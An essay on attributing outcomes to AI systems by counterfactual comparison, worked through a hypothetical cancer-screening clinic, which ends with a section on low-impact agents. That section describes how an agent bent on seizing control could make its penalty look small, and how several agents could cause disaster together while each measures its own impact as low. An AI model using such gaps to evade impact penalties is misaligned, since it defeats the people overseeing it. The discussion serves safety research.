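# Attributing outcomes to an AI system by asking what would have happened without it

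## What it means to say that a system caused an outcome

To attribute an outcome to an AI system is to claim that without the system, the outcome would not have happened or would have been less likely. A hospital makes such a claim when it reports that scan-reading software finds more cancers, and so does a patient who sues because the software missed one. Both compare the actual world with a counterfactual world, the whole world that would result from removing the system. The removal can be carried out or only imagined.

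David Hume defined a cause in 1748 as an object followed by another, where "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), this was the first explicit definition of causation in counterfactual terms. Hume never developed it, and counterfactual analyses became popular only after David Lewis published a full theory in 1973.

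An invented example makes the comparison concrete. A clinic screens patients, and a doctor and an AI system read the same scans. For a patient who has a tumour, the chance that the clinic catches it depends on who is reading:

| Who reads the scan | Chance of catching the tumour |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Doctor alone | 0.70 |
| AI alone | 0.80 |
| Doctor and AI | 0.90 |

The 0.10 covers tumours that come to light some other way, through symptoms for instance.

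### Two possible outcomes, one of them observed

Statisticians express the comparison in terms of potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave a simplified version of a model that he credits to Donald Rubin. In this model, a unit *u*, such as a patient, could receive either a treatment *t* or a control *c*. Its two potential outcomes are $Y_t(u)$, the result under the treatment, and $Y_c(u)$, the result under the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$.

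Suppose *u* is a patient with a tumour, and a doctor reads the scan whether or not the AI is used. The treatment adds the AI, the control leaves it out, and *Y* is 1 if the clinic catches the tumour and 0 if not. The effect is 1 if the clinic catches the tumour only with the AI, 0 if the outcome is the same either way, and −1 if the clinic catches it only without the AI. This last case could happen if the doctor correctly suspects a tumour but drops the suspicion because the AI reports a clean scan.

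Nobody can observe both terms of that subtraction, because the AI either read this patient's scan or did not. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. There are two general ways around it, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to assume that conditions stay the same between tries, so that an earlier result can stand in for the missing one. This is reasonable when a person flicks a light switch on and off, but much less so for patients. The second is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual, ideally by assigning units to treatment or control at random. In the clinic, the average effect of adding the AI to the doctor is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. If the clinic sent only its hardest scans to the AI instead of assigning scans at random, comparing the two groups would mix the difficulty of the scans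 with the contribution of the software.

Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The AI adds 0.20 relative to a doctor working alone, but 0.70 relative to no reader at all. (What to put in the AI's place, its reference state, becomes a harder choice once people have adapted to the system.)

A treatment can change individual outcomes even when its average effect is zero. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins list both potential outcomes for 20 imaginary relatives of Zeus who might receive a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant changes the outcome for 12 of them, because it kills six who would have lived and saves six who would have died. We can see this only because the data are invented, since a real trial would show just one of the two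 outcomes for each relative.

### Structural models and the three steps

Potential outcomes describe what would happen but not why. A structural causal model adds the mechanism through a set of equations that state how other variables and background factors determine each variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level, and any meat on the grill cooks according to the flame. When all these conditions hold and the knob is at 3, the flame is high and the meat is well done.

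An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Forcing the flame down to 1 gives rare meat, while the gas level stays at 3. Seeing a low flame is different, because an observer might infer that someone had turned the gas down. Removing the AI from the clinic should be treated as an intervention, which changes whatever depends on the AI but not the patient's history before the visit.

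Under a simple equation for the clinic, it catches a tumour if the tumour surfaces by itself, if the doctor reads the scan and can spot it, or if the AI reads the scan and can spot it. The background factors are whether each tumour will surface by itself and which readers can spot it. Given this equation, the four numbers in the table determine how 100 tumours divide. Ten surface by themselves. Of the other 90, both readers can spot 50, only the AI can spot 20, only the doctor can spot 10, and neither can spot the last 10.

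With such a model one can ask what would have happened in a case that is already over. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, describes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what actually happened.
2. Action: change the variable in question by an intervention.
3. Prediction: solve the equations again, with the inferred background and the changed variable.

*Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, a tutorial by Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), describes a small model in which the steps of abduction, action and prediction matter a lot. A robot gives an eye treatment to half of all patients at random. The treatment blinds the one patient in 100 who has a rare condition and saves the sight of everyone else. Without it, patients with the condition keep their sight and everyone else goes blind. An observer would therefore see half the patients go blind, but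 only 1% would go blind if everyone were treated. Suppose a patient received the treatment and went blind. In the abduction step, we infer that this patient must have the rare condition. In the action step, we withhold the treatment in the model, and in the prediction step, we find that the patient keeps their sight. The treatment was therefore certainly the cause of this patient's blindness, even though it is excellent on average.

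The same steps work for the clinic. Both readers looked at a scan and the clinic caught the tumour. Abduction rules out the 10 tumours in 100 that nobody can spot, which leaves 90. Action removes the AI. In the prediction step, the clinic misses the 20 that only the AI can see. The chance that this catch depended on the AI is therefore 20 in 90, or about 22%, slightly above the 20% from the intervention alone.

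The difference is small here but can be larger. Pearl imagines a room where one fair coin decides whether there is oxygen and another decides whether somebody strikes a match. Fire needs both. Intervening to strike a match gives fire half the time. But if there is no fire, three equally likely combinations remain, and only one has oxygen without a match, so the chance that a match would have started a fire is 1/3. If a single coin decides both oxygen and match, intervening still gives fire half the time, but the chance that a match would have started a fire in a room without one drops to zero, because no fire now means no oxygen.

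The result of a counterfactual comparison depends on what the analyst carries over from the actual world to the imagined one. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a game, where one has to know whether the rerun uses "the same" die roll. A version of this problem is easy to get wrong with language models, which generate text partly at random. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an agent that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 means facing it. A method that carries over the symbol "2" has the agent face the lion, while one that carries over the meaning of the choice, caution, gives the sensible answer.

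Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, doubt that there is a general rule for choosing what to hold fixed. They give the example of American states that sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs caused by their silence about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had disclosed those dangers, people might have lived longer and cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if one imagines people living just as long but in better health, even though the companies' silence also affected how long they lived. Dawid and Musio conclude that what to hold fixed depends on imagination and the question at hand. That seems right, and it means that even a precisely calculated counterfactual can depend on a judgement about what to hold fixed.

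### Many cases and one case

Dawid and Musio separate two questions that people don't usually distinguish when they talk about causes. The first is about the effects of causes, such as what will happen if the clinic adds the AI. The second is about the causes of effects, such as whether the AI brought about this catch. A clinic deciding whether to buy the system needs to answer only the first question, which it can do by comparing two forecasts, 0.90 and 0.70, without considering a parallel world.

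Courts also need to know what caused the outcome in an individual case. More than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had done so in the individual case (specific causation). The court found that the plaintiffs had not established general causation for the lower doses. It was willing to consider general causation for the highest dose, 80 mg, but found no proof of specific causation in the two test cases. Epidemiological evidence is about groups, and Dawid, Musio and Murtas point out in *The Probability of Causation* (2017) that it applies at best indirectly to any one person.

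How indirect is something one can calculate. Write $p_1$ for the chance of a catch with the AI and $p_0$ for the chance without it. The probability of causation, *PC*, is the chance that a catch made with the AI would not have happened without it. Dawid and Musio show that knowing both chances confines it only to a range:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\right) \le PC \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

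With the doctor reading throughout, $p_1$ is 0.90 and $p_0$ is 0.70, so the lower limit is 0.20/0.90, or about 22%, and the upper limit is 0.30/0.90, or about 33%. The lower limit matches the simple equation above, which assumes the AI never makes the doctor miss a tumour they would otherwise have caught. At the upper limit, out of every 100 tumours, the AI helps the doctor catch all 30 they would have missed but makes them miss 10 they would have caught. In both cases the doctor catches 70 tumours without the AI and 90 with it, so even a larger trial of the same kind could not tell the two cases apart.

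Even this range assumes that the patient resembles the patients in the data, and that the AI's presence on the case is unrelated to how the case would have gone. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) argues that even the best possible data on average effects leave some uncertainty about a single case. Further information, such as the size of the tumour, can narrow the range.

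*PC* measures whether the AI was a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. This is narrower than being an actual cause, which is something that caused one particular outcome. If both readers marked the same tumour, neither was a but-for cause of its detection, but it would be odd to conclude that nothing caused the detection.

### Contribution and blame

Whether a system made a difference and whether anyone deserves blame are separate questions, and experiments suggest that people treat them as separate. Tsirtsis and colleagues review a study in which people watched ball A strike ball B, which then rolled through a gate. Ratings of whether A caused this correlated almost perfectly (0.96) with other ratings of whether B would have missed the gate without A. In a second study, one character tried to reach a star while another tried to help or hinder. A model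 of what would have happened otherwise predicted judgements of the second character's responsibility less well (0.84), but adding what that character seemed to intend raised the correlation to 0.96.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, define an action's blameworthiness as the amount by which it raises the chance of a bad outcome compared with a reference action, or zero if it does not raise it. In the clinic, the chance of missing a tumour is 0.20 with the AI alone, 0.10 with both readers, and 0.30 with the doctor alone. Letting the AI read alone therefore scores 0.10 compared with using both readers, but zero compared with using the doctor alone. Whether the decision is blameworthy depends on what the clinic ought to have done, and a formal model of blame has to take that standard from outside the model.

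Qi, Schölkopf and Jin go further when they consider single cases. Suppose an AI decides a case wrongly without flagging it for human review, and the human would have got it wrong too. They still assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging mechanism, because a trustworthy system should ask for help. This may be a good rule for designers, but it assigns responsibility even though, as they grant, a flag would not have changed the outcome.

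### Removing one reader at a time

If the clinic only wants to measure each reader's contribution, not assign blame, the obvious test is to remove one reader and keep the other. The resulting change in the outcome is the leave-one-out effect.

- Removing the AI takes the chance of a catch from 0.90 to 0.70, a loss of 0.20.
- Removing the doctor takes it from 0.90 to 0.80, a loss of 0.10.

These two effects add up to 0.30, but removing both readers lowers the chance from 0.90 to 0.10, a loss of 0.80. That leaves 0.50 of the loss unaccounted for.

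Under the simple equation, the missing 0.50 is the 50 tumours in every 100 that both the doctor and the AI can spot. These catches are overdetermined, meaning that each of two factors present is enough by itself. Removing one reader at a time credits these catches to neither, because the other reader still makes them. Starting with no readers and measuring what each would add alone has the opposite fault. The doctor adds 0.60 and the AI adds 0.70, which makes 1.30, because the same 50 tumours are counted twice.

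*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats the run of an AI agent, a program that works through a task in steps, as a structural causal model, and reruns it from a chosen step to see whether a failure goes away. Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Rerunning the first step while the second stays wrong makes the first look fully to blame, and the same holds the other way round, so the two effects add up to about 2 even though there was only one failure. If the other step is rerun as well, each effect falls to about 0.

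All of these figures are valid, but they suit different decisions. A clinic that already employs the doctor and is deciding whether to keep paying for the AI should use 0.20. A clinic with no doctor to hire should use 0.70, which the company selling the software will probably cite too. Leave-one-out effects can't be used to divide the 0.80 between the two readers, for a bonus or a damages award, because they don't add up to 0.80. Later methods are designed to produce shares that do. One of these is the Shapley value, which averages a participant's added value over every order of joining.

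## Why an embedded system has no single absent version

The clinic calculations so far assume that a doctor working alone has a 0.70 chance of catching a tumour, which fits a doctor who reads scans unaided every day. Suppose instead that the clinic has used the AI for five years and the doctor, now out of practice, would have only a 0.60 chance without it. Together the doctor and the AI still have a 0.90 chance, so the clinic's results would not reveal the decline. But "the clinic without the AI" could now mean a clinic that never bought the system or one that has just lost it.

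An AI system is embedded when people, institutions and other software have adapted to its presence. Removing it might leave those adaptations in place, undo them, or bring in something new, depending on how one imagines the removal. The main candidates are these:

| Removal | Who reads the scan instead | What the AI adds to the chance of a catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never built, so never deployed | A doctor in practice (0.70) | 0.20 |
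| Switched off today | A doctor out of practice (0.60) | 0.30 |
| Present but inactive | A doctor out of practice who thinks the AI has checked the scan | 0.30 or more |
| Replaced by a person | The doctor and a second doctor | Depends on what the second doctor can spot |
| Replaced by an older or rival model | The doctor and the older model (0.85) | 0.05 |
| One running copy removed | The doctor and another copy of the same AI | 0 |
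| All copies removed | A doctor out of practice, here and at every other clinic | 0.30 here, plus effects elsewhere |

The choice of comparison can also reverse the conclusion about a single patient. Of every 100 tumours, there were once 50 that both the doctor and the AI could spot and 20 that only the AI could spot. If the doctor has lost the ability to spot 10 of those 50, there are now 40 that both can spot and 30 that only the AI can. When the AI catches one of those 10 tumours, it is not a but-for cause of the catch compared with a clinic that never had the AI, because a doctor who had stayed in practice would have seen the tumour anyway. It is a but-for cause compared with a clinic that switched the AI off this morning, because the doctor there would have missed the tumour.

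### Where the ambiguity comes from

The gap between 0.20 and 0.30 comes from adaptation. The AI added 0.20 when it arrived, and the other 0.10 reflects skill that the doctor lost by relying on it. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of loss in real clinics. The clinic might also have let a second reader go or taken on more patients. Some of these changes reverse after a shutdown. If the doctor regains the old skill within a year, the AI's contribution falls back from 0.30 to 0.20 over that year, so anyone using the "switched off" comparison must also specify when the AI was switched off.

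Substitution, by contrast, lowers the estimate of what the system adds. A clinic that loses one product usually buys another, and if the older model reaches 0.85 with the doctor, the current one adds only 0.05. Similarly, if this developer had never built the system, a rival might have sold the clinic something similar, and then the 0.20 would be too high.

People also act on what they expect a system to do. If the clinic announces the shutdown six months ahead, the doctor can practise and the manager can hire someone, but neither has time if the server fails overnight. The worst case may be a system that is present but inactive, because the doctor takes its silence to mean the scan is clean.

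A developer typically runs many copies of one model, and if one copy stops, another takes over its work. Removing any single copy therefore changes nothing, but removing all of them makes this clinic's outcome worse by 0.30. This is another case of overdetermination, here between copies of the same program. Removing all the copies would also affect the hospital where the clinic refers its difficult cases, if that hospital uses the same model.

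### Obesity and the well-defined intervention

Epidemiologists have debated a similar problem for years, mainly using the example of body weight. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) objected that studies estimating how many deaths obesity causes compare people with different body mass indexes (weight relative to height) without specifying what would change the index. Two methods could bring the same person to the same index and still lead to different chances of dying. That difference would violate a condition called consistency, under which the outcome we observe for a treated person is that person's potential outcome under the treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that when consistency fails, an analyst is comparing different treatments under the same label.

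The textbook *Causal Inference* gives the example of Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between 35 and 40. If he gains them by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49, but if he gains them by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. So the question "What if Zeus gained 20 kilograms?" has no single answer.

No description of an intervention can be complete, but according to the textbook, it only has to be free of vagueness that matters. A study of running should specify how long and how hard people run, but need not specify whether they go round the park clockwise. Experts decide which details matter, and later research may prove them wrong. Which details matter also depends on the outcome. If employers reject applicants who look obese in a photograph, it may make no difference how the applicants gained the weight. In the clinic, it probably makes no difference to the catch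 rate whether someone cancels the licence or unplugs the server, but it matters a lot whether the doctor has kept in practice.

A written protocol can still leave out something that affects the outcome, such as how surgeons are assigned to patients. The textbook describes two hypothetical randomized trials of the same operation, with identical patients and protocols. In one, the experienced surgeons get the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, the hospital assigns surgeons without regard to risk, and many more patients die.

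VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, handle such cases by writing $Y(a, k)$ for the outcome under version *k* of treatment *a*. With three surgeons, a patient has three potential outcomes under surgery: $Y(1,1)$, $Y(1,2)$ and $Y(1,3)$. The control condition can have versions too. For the clinic, let *a* = 0 mean the absence of the current AI. The average of $Y(0,k)$ is then 0.70 for a doctor in practice, 0.60 for a doctor out of practice and 0.85 for a doctor with the older model.

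It is still possible to define an overall effect. Let $K^a(a)$ be the version that a person would in fact receive under treatment *a*. The overall effect is

$$E[Y(1, K^1(1))] - E[Y(0, K^0(0))].$$

Suppose that, without the AI, half the clinics would have a doctor who has kept in practice and half would have one who is out of practice. The average chance of a catch without the AI is then 0.65, and the overall effect is 0.25. A health ministry might want this number, although it is wrong for every individual clinic. VanderWeele and Hernan similarly defend averaging over surgeons, because a patient who can choose surgery but not the surgeon needs that average. They add that such an average always reflects how people currently assign the versions. A treatment can be better than the control on average even if a rarely used version of the control would beat every version of the treatment.

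Every clinic with an embedded AI may run the same software, while the absence of that software takes many forms. Analysts often assume instead that only the treatment has versions. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, on liver transplants, allows for livers of different quality but treats survival without a transplant as having just one version, which may be reasonable in that setting.

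### Does the requirement ask too much?

Some epidemiologists object to the requirement that a cause be a well-defined intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that it would rule out obesity, high blood pressure and inherited mutations as causes, even though epidemiology has a long record of studying such states. Researchers would then study only interventions rather than the causes of disease. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* argues that researchers should state plainly which comparisons their estimate includes, since arguably no exposure is consistent in the strictest sense and one can always find some variation in it.

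Pearl's (2018) *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, a reply that borrows Hernán and Taubman's title, rejects their argument outright. In Pearl's notation, $do(X=x)$ means setting *X* to *x* by the smallest change that achieves it, leaving everything else alone. The effect of obesity is whatever the body does in response to that change, however a person came to be obese. Pearl compares it to the pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Such knowledge is also useful, because if smoking had no effect on cancer, we would know without further trials that a cigarette tax could not reduce cancer rates.

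I find Pearl's argument persuasive for pressure, and it carries over to the clinic if the variables have dates. Let $A_1$ record whether the clinic has used the AI over the past five years, and $A_2$ whether it uses the AI today. The doctor's skill depends on $A_1$, and the catch depends on that skill and on $A_2$. For a clinic that has in fact used the AI all along,

$$P(\text{catch} \mid do(A_2=0)) = 0.60, \qquad P(\text{catch} \mid do(A_1=0,\ A_2=0)) = 0.70.$$

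Both numbers are well defined, and neither depends on how the clinic removed the software. But someone still has to choose between them, because "without the AI" could mean either. The choice is harder still for replacement, because "not this AI" could mean an older model, a second doctor or nobody at all. Pearl accepts that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" gives a range of values unless we add further assumptions. For the removals in the clinic that have a fixed number, the values range from 0, when another copy takes over, to 0.30.

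### The closest world and the replaced equation

Philosophers have proposed a different way to pick out one absent version. In David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes Lewis's example of a party. If Otto had come, the party would have been lively, but if Otto and Anna had both come, it would have been dreary. Both statements can be true, because Anna stays at home in the most similar world where Otto comes. Similarly, a clinic might miss a tumour if it didn't have the AI, but catch it if it didn't have the AI and used the older model.

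Lewis distinguished two ways of choosing the closest world without the AI. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the laws of cause and effect and changes the earlier conditions. The AI would be absent today because the clinic turned it down five years ago, so the doctor would have kept in practice. A non-backtracking counterfactual keeps the past and allows a "small miracle", a minor breach of the laws just before the event. The AI would inexplicably fail this morning, and the doctor would be out of practice. Lewis's usual preference for non-backtracking counterfactuals would therefore give the AI 0.30, but that preference can hardly settle whether the clinic should have bought the AI.

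*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines similarity precisely enough to compute. It describes each state of the world by a list of facts and a list of causal rules. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps all the actual rules that the other keeps and changes only facts that the other also changes. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the rules. In the paper's example, a video game character stands still, and pressing key 3 would make it jump. Under this definition, if the player had pressed the key, the character only *might* have jumped. One closest state keeps the rule and changes two facts, the key and the jump. Another breaks the rule and changes only the key. Neither is closer, so the answer becomes "would" only when the question also specifies that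 the rule stays fixed. Even a precise measure of similarity can therefore fail to settle the analyst's main question of how much of the world should change.

Pearl's alternative is to intervene on a structural causal model, which doesn't require ranking worlds by similarity. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, gives the example of a forest fire that starts if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. Replacing the equation for lightning with "no lightning" gives a model in which there is a fire exactly when the arsonist drops a match.

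Halpern then worked out how far the two methods agree. In models without feedback, where no variable affects itself through others, Pearl's models correspond exactly to a special class of Lewis's structures. In a slightly wider class, which allows some feedback but still gives every intervention exactly one solution, some statements that hold in all of Lewis's structures fail in Pearl's models. An embedded system has a lot of feedback, since the doctor's habits might shape the AI's next update, which then shapes the doctor's habits. Dating the variables, as with $A_1$ and $A_2$, usually turns such a loop into a chain, where the methods can agree.

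The agreement covers only statements that name a definite alternative. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that "if *X* were not *x*" has one meaning when *X* has two possible values, but two readings when it has more. The result may have to follow in the closest state where *X* has another value, or it may only have to follow for some other value. Suppose the current AI and the older model can both spot a tumour that the doctor can't. On the first reading, if the older model is the closest alternative, the clinic would have caught the tumour anyway. On the second, the current AI made the difference, because the clinic would have missed the tumour with nothing in the AI's place.

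The expression $do(A_2=0)$ also doesn't specify whether the clinic manager should unplug the server, cancel the contract or tell the doctor to ignore the screen. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* warns that using one symbol for both a step in a calculation and an action in the world can hide this ambiguity. A model's predictions can be tested only after someone has decided which real actions count as the intervention.

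### Systems that others predict or copy

People may react to a prediction of what an AI will do as well as to its presence, and other machines may run the same program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and can treat it as a function from button presses to results, with Emmy, who lives inside her environment and for whom her own choice is just another fact about the world.

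This makes even a trivial choice hard to analyse. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and keeps whatever it takes. It searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that taking $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5. To see why, consider the statement P: "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0."

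1. If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5.
2. P would then be true. Its first half would describe what happened, and its second half would start from something false, which makes a conditional true in ordinary logic.
3. So one can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, it follows that P itself is provable.
4. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

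A program that is certain of its own choice can't use ordinary conditional probability to evaluate the alternatives, because the probability of a result given an action with probability zero is 0/0, which is undefined. For attribution, this means that when a program's code and input determine its output, we can't find out what a different output would have led to by assuming that output and reasoning from there. We have to treat the output as if the code didn't determine it, and then decide what else to treat that way.

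The choice between overriding one output and changing the program matters when the AI has copies. Suppose a patient takes the same scan to a second clinic, which runs the same AI and whose doctor can spot the same tumours as the first. When both doctors are in practice, 20 tumours in 100 can be spotted only by the AI. If the AI's output is overridden at one clinic, the other clinic still catches those 20. If the program is changed so that it no longer flags such tumours, both clinics miss all 20. Overriding a single output also requires imagining a strange world in which the same program gives two different answers for the same scan. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and has less control over other programs the less they resemble it. They leave open how this would work.

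Prediction has a similar effect even when there are no copies. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might benefit the guard because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but an applicant disposed to steal would not be hired. Using rare random thefts to estimate the effect of stealing would therefore give the wrong answer for a guard who steals routinely.

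In one of their examples, Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Suppose Alice always hides her card, and this time it is low. Bob says 1/2, so she loses 25 cents. If she had shown this one card, she would have lost nothing. But if her rule were to show every low card, Bob, who is good at reasoning about Alice, would know that any hidden card was high. She would lose nothing on low cards and a dollar on high ones, an average of 50 cents, compared with 25 cents when she hides every card. So hiding this card cost her 25 cents, even though her rule of hiding every card saves her an average of 25 cents a game.

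The same reversal can happen with an AI system whose behaviour others learn to expect. A fraud detector that blocks an honest payment does harm in that case, but the rule behind that decision may deter thieves who never show up in the data. Imagining only that decision removed reveals the harm, but we have to imagine the whole rule removed to see any deterrence.

Demski and Garrabrant also ask whether correct counterfactuals exist. Anyone who describes a decision problem from outside has already divided the world into an agent and a hole where another agent could go, and Demski and Garrabrant consider this division most of the work of defining a counterfactual. They don't conclude that counterfactuals are merely invented, since intelligent agents do somehow make decisions. But people who attribute outcomes to an AI always work from outside, so they have to decide whether to remove one output,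 one copy or the whole program.

### Choosing the contrast

If every removal needs a replacement, perhaps a causal claim should name the replacement. Philosophers call this view contrastive causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists three forms, which add an alternative to the effect, to the cause, or to both. Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* defends the third, in which a full causal claim reads "*c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**".

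Schaffer's example is a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" brings it to the station slowly, and "express" brings it there fast. Setting the switch to local rather than broken causes the passengers to arrive, but setting it to local rather than express only causes them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. In the clinic, using the current AI rather than nothing might cause a catch, while using it rather than the older model might only bring the catch forward by a month.

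In Lewis's simpler explanation, every factor that made a difference is a cause, and the context only affects which causes are worth mentioning. Schaffer replies that people deny that the unmentioned factors are causes, rather than accepting them as true but irrelevant. Forest rangers will say that lightning caused the fire and oxygen did not, whereas visitors from a planet without oxygen might well blame the oxygen. This seems a fair point about how people talk, although Schaffer admits he has no good account of how a sentence picks up its two contrasts when nobody says them aloud.

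A rival group of philosophers, including Peter Menzies, Christopher Hitchcock and Ned Hall, hold that a cause is a departure from what is normal, so the right comparison is with the normal state of affairs. This explains why the rangers ignore the oxygen. It also fits an example from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An Indian peasant may call a drought the cause of a famine, while the World Food Authority blames the government for not building up reserves, presumably because it expects governments to prepare for droughts.

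As Schaffer notes, the leading theories of normality already contain a set of contrasts and add a label that marks some of them as normal. The two views therefore disagree only about whether the label should decide the matter. For an embedded AI, I doubt that it can, because a system that spreads widely enough changes the standard by which people judge its effects. While the software is new, a doctor reading alone is normal, and people credit the AI with the extra tumours found. Once every clinic has it, reading with the AI is normal, and people will say that a tumour went unnoticed because the system was down. This shift can happen even if no one's chance of spotting a tumour has changed.

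The purpose of the question is a better guide. A clinic asking whether it was right to buy the AI should compare the current outcome with never having had it, which gives 0.20. A clinic deciding whether to cancel should start from 0.30 and allow for the doctor's recovery, and one deciding whether to pay for the newest version should use 0.05. Designers of low-impact agents often use a world in which the agent was never switched on, while a court may imagine only the breach removed, with the rest of the system still running. Once the purpose is clear, readers can criticize the choice of comparison. If a vendor quotes 0.30 to prove that the purchase was a success, the figure is accurate but overstates the benefit of buying, because a third of it is skill that the doctor would still have if the clinic had never bought the software.

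## Baselines for AI agents meant to change little

Some AI safety researchers have tried to build the comparison with a world without the AI into the AI's own objective. They worry that a powerful agent might pursue a harmless goal by drastic means, for instance by shutting down the internet to stop spam. Since nobody can list in advance every harm the agent should avoid, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed penalizing it for any large change to the world. The agent would maximize

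$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures how far the world differs from one without the agent, and $\mu$ sets the weight of that difference. The designers would cap $u$ at a level that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, and leave $R$ uncapped, so that success at the task can't make up for an enormous change.

Calculating $R$ requires a counterfactual world, which this research calls the baseline. A hospital that picks the wrong baseline gets a misleading figure. An agent that maximizes $U$ acts on the figure, so the wrong baseline can lead it to do harm.

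### A signal on a noisy wire

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the attempt to switch the AI on fails. In their setup, the AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire that crosses a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas. The signal almost always arrives (event $X$), but very occasionally the noise blocks it and the AI stays off (event $\neg X$). The AI compares its forecast of the world given $X$ with its forecast given $\neg X$.

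The wire has to be noisy because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. The same 0/0 arises when a program assigns probability 1 to its own choice and then conditions on a different one. The chance of failure can be as small as the designers like, provided it isn't zero, since a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is. A random failure, such as one caused by noise in a gas, also keeps the two worlds alike in other respects, much as a coin toss does in a randomized trial. If the AI had stayed off because its developer went bankrupt, the world without it would also differ from ours in the bankruptcy.

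In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein admit that after a failed start people would probably try again. The world given $\neg X$ would then soon contain the same AI, started slightly later. This could defeat the scheme, because an agent that was going to seize control of the world could predict that the later AI would do the same. The two futures would then look alike, and the penalty would be small. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that other techniques could make the agent disregard later attempts, but they leave the details for elsewhere.

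They would also seal the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. People may behave differently if they know an AI is on, even if it does nothing, so the box is meant to ensure that any visible difference comes from the AI's decisions.

Even a harmless AI moves countless atoms, and small changes can grow. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then votes for Alice instead of Bob, which decides an election. They don't want to count this as a high impact, because many small events could have swung such a close vote. The agent therefore compares probabilities rather than two particular histories. If it can't predict how breakfast will affect the vote, it incurs no penalty for that effect.

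To ignore the atoms, they group possible worlds into cells, a step called coarse-graining. The designers choose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Two worlds fall into the same cell if all these quantities match. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, one version of the penalty is

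$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|.$$

The designers have to leave out any quantity that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of the other quantities.

Taken literally, the maximum is a weak test when there are many cells. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells without the AI, and any of a million entirely different cells with it. The largest difference in probability for any single cell is then only one in a million. Adding up the absolute differences over all cells would show how large the change is, and Armstrong and Levinstein do allow softer versions of the maximum.

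The weight $\mu$ is also hard to set. The obvious method is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. But the next step down might take the agent straight from inaction to danger, and there may be no safe value in between. *RLVP* (2026), which trains agents with penalties that a program can verify, illustrates the inactive end of this range. A penalty with no reward for the task reduced task success to zero in every run.

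Agents that each have a low impact can still have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein use this in an example where an asteroid is heading for Earth and two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each AI acts as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so the AI's own coordinate would change almost nothing, and it can output the right answer without a large penalty. Together the two coordinates save the planet. Agents that measure their impact this way could also cause a disaster together while each calculates that its own impact is low.

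### Three baselines and what they reward

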